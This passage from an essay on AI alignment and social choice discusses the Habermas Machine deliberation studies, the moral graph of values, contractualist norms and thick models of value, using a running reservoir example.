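Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. Group agreement is the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Participants said their view had moved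 closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Agreement within groups rose again. On some questions, separate groups also moved in the same direction:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
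| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. These comparisons were exploratory, and the evidence is weaker for the last two rows than for the first two.

### New information, new values or persuasion

Someone who came to support a higher minimum wage may have decided that it would eliminate fewer jobs than she had thought, or she may have begun to care more about low pay than about lost jobs. Or a fluent statement, presented as her group's view, may have swayed her without giving her a good reason. Her rating would change in the same way in all three cases.

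In an experiment that bears on the first explanation, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without a mediator, and group agreement did not change. Agreement should have risen if the facts and arguments in those opinions were enough to move people. The comparison is imperfect because these participants wrote no critiques, and writing one may itself make a person reconsider. But opinions also converged in groups where human mediators wrote the winning statement, and those groups wrote no critiques either. The group statement therefore seems to matter, perhaps because it brings together arguments that are hard to compare when scattered over five paragraphs, or because it shows people what the others would accept.

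The researchers also checked whether the machine pushed people towards one side. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further towards it. In the representative sample, the machine's lean had no clear link to the group's movement. This is evidence against crude bias, but it does not rule out persuasion. A statement in the middle of the scale can still persuade people, and their movement towards the middle would then look like a compromise.

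Questions like the earlier one about a treatment with a stated success rate could also separate beliefs from values here. Before and after deliberation, researchers could ask people how many jobs they think a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and whether they would support the increase if it were certain to eliminate a stated number of jobs. To test for persuasion, they could give some groups an equally fluent statement that did not reflect the group's opinions.

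The distinction matters because the machine cannot check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement, and their version of a citizens' assembly left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. If everyone in a group wrongly expects a dry month, the machine may find a statement about the reservoir that they all support, even though acting on it would flood Jonas's house.

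People could also all support a statement for incompatible reasons. Both groups in Mongin's example would endorse a statement that simply called for the bridge. Because the machine selects statements by predicted agreement, it might favour ones that leave the reasons out, although the outside judges' ratings suggest that it does not do this often. A statement that gave both groups' reasons would at least show them that they expected opposite things from the bridge. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement, in which case their support does not settle what to do.

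Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Private exchanges with a machine leave little room for that, and Tessler and colleagues concede that participants lose non-verbal cues and the chance to get to know each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few studies have measured how well language models support deliberation. The Habermas Machine experiments date from 2023 and used a language model now several generations old, so a current system might write better statements and be more persuasive.

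### How the moral graph collects values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people about their values instead of their positions. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that is not merely a means to something else. For a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place where they can talk intimately is a value because it expresses something she cherishes, whereas needing the restaurant to be open is not.

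They recruited 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If participants replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked about a time when they had acted on it and what they had paid attention to.

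GPT-4 used these answers to write a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when choosing. For example, the card for igniting curiosity includes signs of real interest and chances to guide someone towards a passion. The process produced a card for 97 per cent of participants. The system then merged cards that seemed to express the same value, leaving 85 cards.

One interview shows how a card can differ from what a person meant. The chatbot offered a woman who had called abortion murder a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot said the card concerned only its conversations with her, and she accepted it for fellow Christians. But the graph is meant to guide a model that serves everybody, so it records her as endorsing a broader principle than the one she accepted.

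Next, participants compared values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may capture what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from an old value to a new one, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

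### An example with three values

On the homework question, participants compared instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and creating a healthy family environment. They judged curiosity wiser than discipline when motivation was the problem, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity gets there more effectively. They judged neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other, because switching between them would change a person's aim rather than help her understand it better.

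To pick winners, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Imagine someone who starts at a random value and repeatedly moves through the graph. At each step she follows an arrow with a probability of 85 per cent, the usual setting, and otherwise jumps to a random value. If no arrow leaves the value she is at, she always jumps. Each value's score is the share of time she spends there. The first row below uses the judgements from the study, and we have invented the others:

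| Majority judgements | Discipline | Curiosity | Family life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity is wiser than discipline | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Also, family life is wiser than curiosity | 18% | 34% | 47% |
| Also, discipline is wiser than family life | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Discipline is not on the list, and nobody ranks the other two | – | 50% | 50% |

The second row shows the advantage of PageRank. Curiosity and family life each have one arrow pointing to them, so counting arrows would give a tie. PageRank puts family life first because the arrow to family life comes from a value that people already consider wiser than another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to finding a job candidate by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

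They hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. In 60 interviews about abortion, participants said they had had or considered one. The value these participants expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, though it concerns one value on one question.

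About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's comments, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant question. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so these answers are about the process, not how a chatbot trained on the graph would behave.

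### Does more information avoid Arrow's problem?

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that their method could overcome some of the impasses of social choice theory, because it records why people hold their preferences and how their values fit together. They cite Sen's view that the lesson of Arrow's theorem is to use more information, but leave a full argument to later work.

Some disagreements disappear when people supply more information. Two parents who argue about discipline may be thinking of different children, and the graph can recommend one value for a bored child and another for an anxious child. A ranking without contexts would record the parents' views as conflicting.

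When people disagree about the same context, their judgements still have to be combined. The moral graph does this by majority vote on pairs, which can produce a Condorcet cycle. The majorities in the third row of the table form such a cycle, and PageRank gives a three-way tie. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not resolve these cycles. They suggest using separate models for different users, or another method such as voting.

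They found only one small cycle and left it out. But the graph's 100 arrows connect fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. A three-way cycle needs arrows between all three pairs in a group of three values, and few groups have them, so a denser graph might contain many more cycles.

PageRank also violates Arrow's independence condition. In the first row of the table, curiosity scores higher than family life, although participants declined to rank one above the other. The extra points come from discipline, and if we remove it, curiosity and family life tie, as in the last row. If the three values competed in the same context, a model that always followed the highest score would choose curiosity over family life only because discipline was included.

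The judgements of wisdom may also contain forecasts. In the study's story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator finds routines exhausting, discovers astronomy, and learns that curiosity is a more sustainable way to grow. A reader who agrees that the narrator became wiser may be agreeing with a claim about what motivates people. That claim could be false, and two parents with the same aims could disagree about it. The values cards exclude criteria that are only means to an end, but comparing the cards can bring beliefs about means back in.

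GPT-4 chose which values to compare and wrote each story so that the change would look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result and that a convincing story might sway people either way. A simple check would be to show other participants the reverse story, in which an aimless enthusiast discovers the rewards of discipline. If they approved of that change too, the arrows would partly reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

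### Norms that people could agree to

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether AI developers should combine preferences at all. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and break it into four claims: that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

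They object to the last claim for several reasons. The preferences developers collect may not reflect people's welfare or how it is acceptable to treat them. Finding the policy that best satisfies everyone's combined preferences is computationally intractable, and people can gain by misreporting what they want. Developers also confuse a judgement about one norm with an overall preference. For example, an annotator who marks an answer as more harmful has not said that she would prefer a chatbot never to give it.

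Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. A tutor and a general assistant would follow different standards, and nobody would need one utility function for all of humanity. This is a form of contractualism, the view that principles get their authority from the agreement people could reach about them. Some contractualists look for agreement on terms that serve everyone's interests, and others for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

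At the reservoir, the village could agree once on a norm for the AI operator to follow, instead of having it add up Ines's and Jonas's utilities every month. The norm might be that the operator must open the gates whenever the official forecast gives a chance of heavy rain above 50 per cent, and that Jonas will help on Ines's farm in return. Each could then plan around the rule, and neither could change the operator's decision by exaggerating.

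Negotiating every norm in this way would be slow, so resource-rational contractualism, a 2025 proposal, would have AI systems estimate what the parties would agree to. The systems would use simple rules in familiar cases and reason more thoroughly when a case is new or important. People already seem to do something similar when they ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do, or imagine the bargain they would strike if they had time to talk.

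### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the institutions around AI. Some of these researchers also worked on the Habermas Machine or the moral graph. They argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people if the operator's goals are wrong. A user may want real connection with friends, but a social network measures her daily activity, advertisers count views, and investors look at revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what she wanted. Full-stack alignment means aligning AI systems and these institutions with people's values at the same time.

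Edelman and colleagues think neither preferences nor plain text can carry values through such a chain. A preference ordering does not distinguish an addiction from a commitment, and corrections such as Bernheim and Rangel's rely on a judgement from outside the theory. Text lets people give reasons, but a principle such as "The AI should be fun", from one public consultation, gives a model little guidance.

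They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or norm without prescribing which ones people should hold. A model might accept only criteria that people see as part of living well, or only norms a community actually practises. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an oversight. The moral graph is their main example.

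This could help with a problem from the last section, where Bob and Diana had identical numbers but it seemed right for an app to influence only Diana. A thick model could record that exercise fits what Diana already cares about and that Bob's conversion didn't correct a mistake. But someone would still have to judge what counts as a correction, and believers in the conspiracy theory would say Bob had learned something. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

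Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent did not define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences in their place, and 91 per cent did not refer to specific groups whose values an AI system should follow. They also report that 53 per cent treated values as unchanging, but this figure is unreliable because the readers agreed on that question only about half the time. The sample is also skewed towards papers that use preferences, because every paper in it cited at least one of four influential works, including the original papers on training AI systems with human preferences.

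In place of preferences, Smart and colleagues point to anthropology, which treats values as something people form and express in particular social settings. The anthropologist David Graeber, for example, described value as the way people represent to themselves the importance of their own actions, in a form their society recognises. This view supports the moral graph's use of contexts and suggests that Americans' judgements about homework may not transfer to other countries. Smart and colleagues do not propose a way to collect such values or to decide between them when they conflict.

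### The case for keeping a rule

A defender of aggregation can accept most of this criticism and still ask what happens when people fail to agree. Given the same forecast, Ines wants the gates to open only when the chance of heavy rain is above 83 per cent, while Jonas wants them to open whenever it is above 17 per cent. Any threshold in between is a possible compromise, but they may not agree on one after discussion. If the norm requires both to consent, the present arrangement stays in place until they do, which favours whoever prefers it. Otherwise, the village needs some other way to choose a threshold, which would be a social choice rule.

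The systems in this section support this point. The Habermas Machine holds two elections to choose each statement, and Tessler and colleagues expect a plurality of views to persist after deliberation. The moral graph relies on majorities throughout. Contractualists can reply that people could agree to a voting rule, and may accept losing a vote more readily if they helped choose the rule. This is a good answer, but it uses contractualism to justify aggregation rather than replace it.

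Agreement on a norm also depends on the effects people expect it to have. Suppose the gates now always stay closed, and the village considers the 50 per cent threshold. In some months the official forecast will be 60 per cent, and in all others it will be so low that both want to hold the water. In a month with a 60 per cent forecast, Ines loses 2.8 points and Jonas gains 5.2 if the gates open. His help on the farm gives her 1 point a month and takes 1 from him. Ines expects such a forecast in one month out of ten, so she expects to gain 1 − 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.72 points a month. Jonas expects it in nine months out of ten, so he expects to gain 0.9 × 5.2 − 1 = 3.68, and both sign. If such forecasts come every second month, Ines loses an average of 0.4 points a month under a norm she freely accepted.

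A contractualist might say that only informed agreement counts. To respect this condition, an AI system would have to use a world model to predict how often such forecasts will come, and a model of Ines to predict what she would sign if she knew. The villagers might disagree with both predictions.
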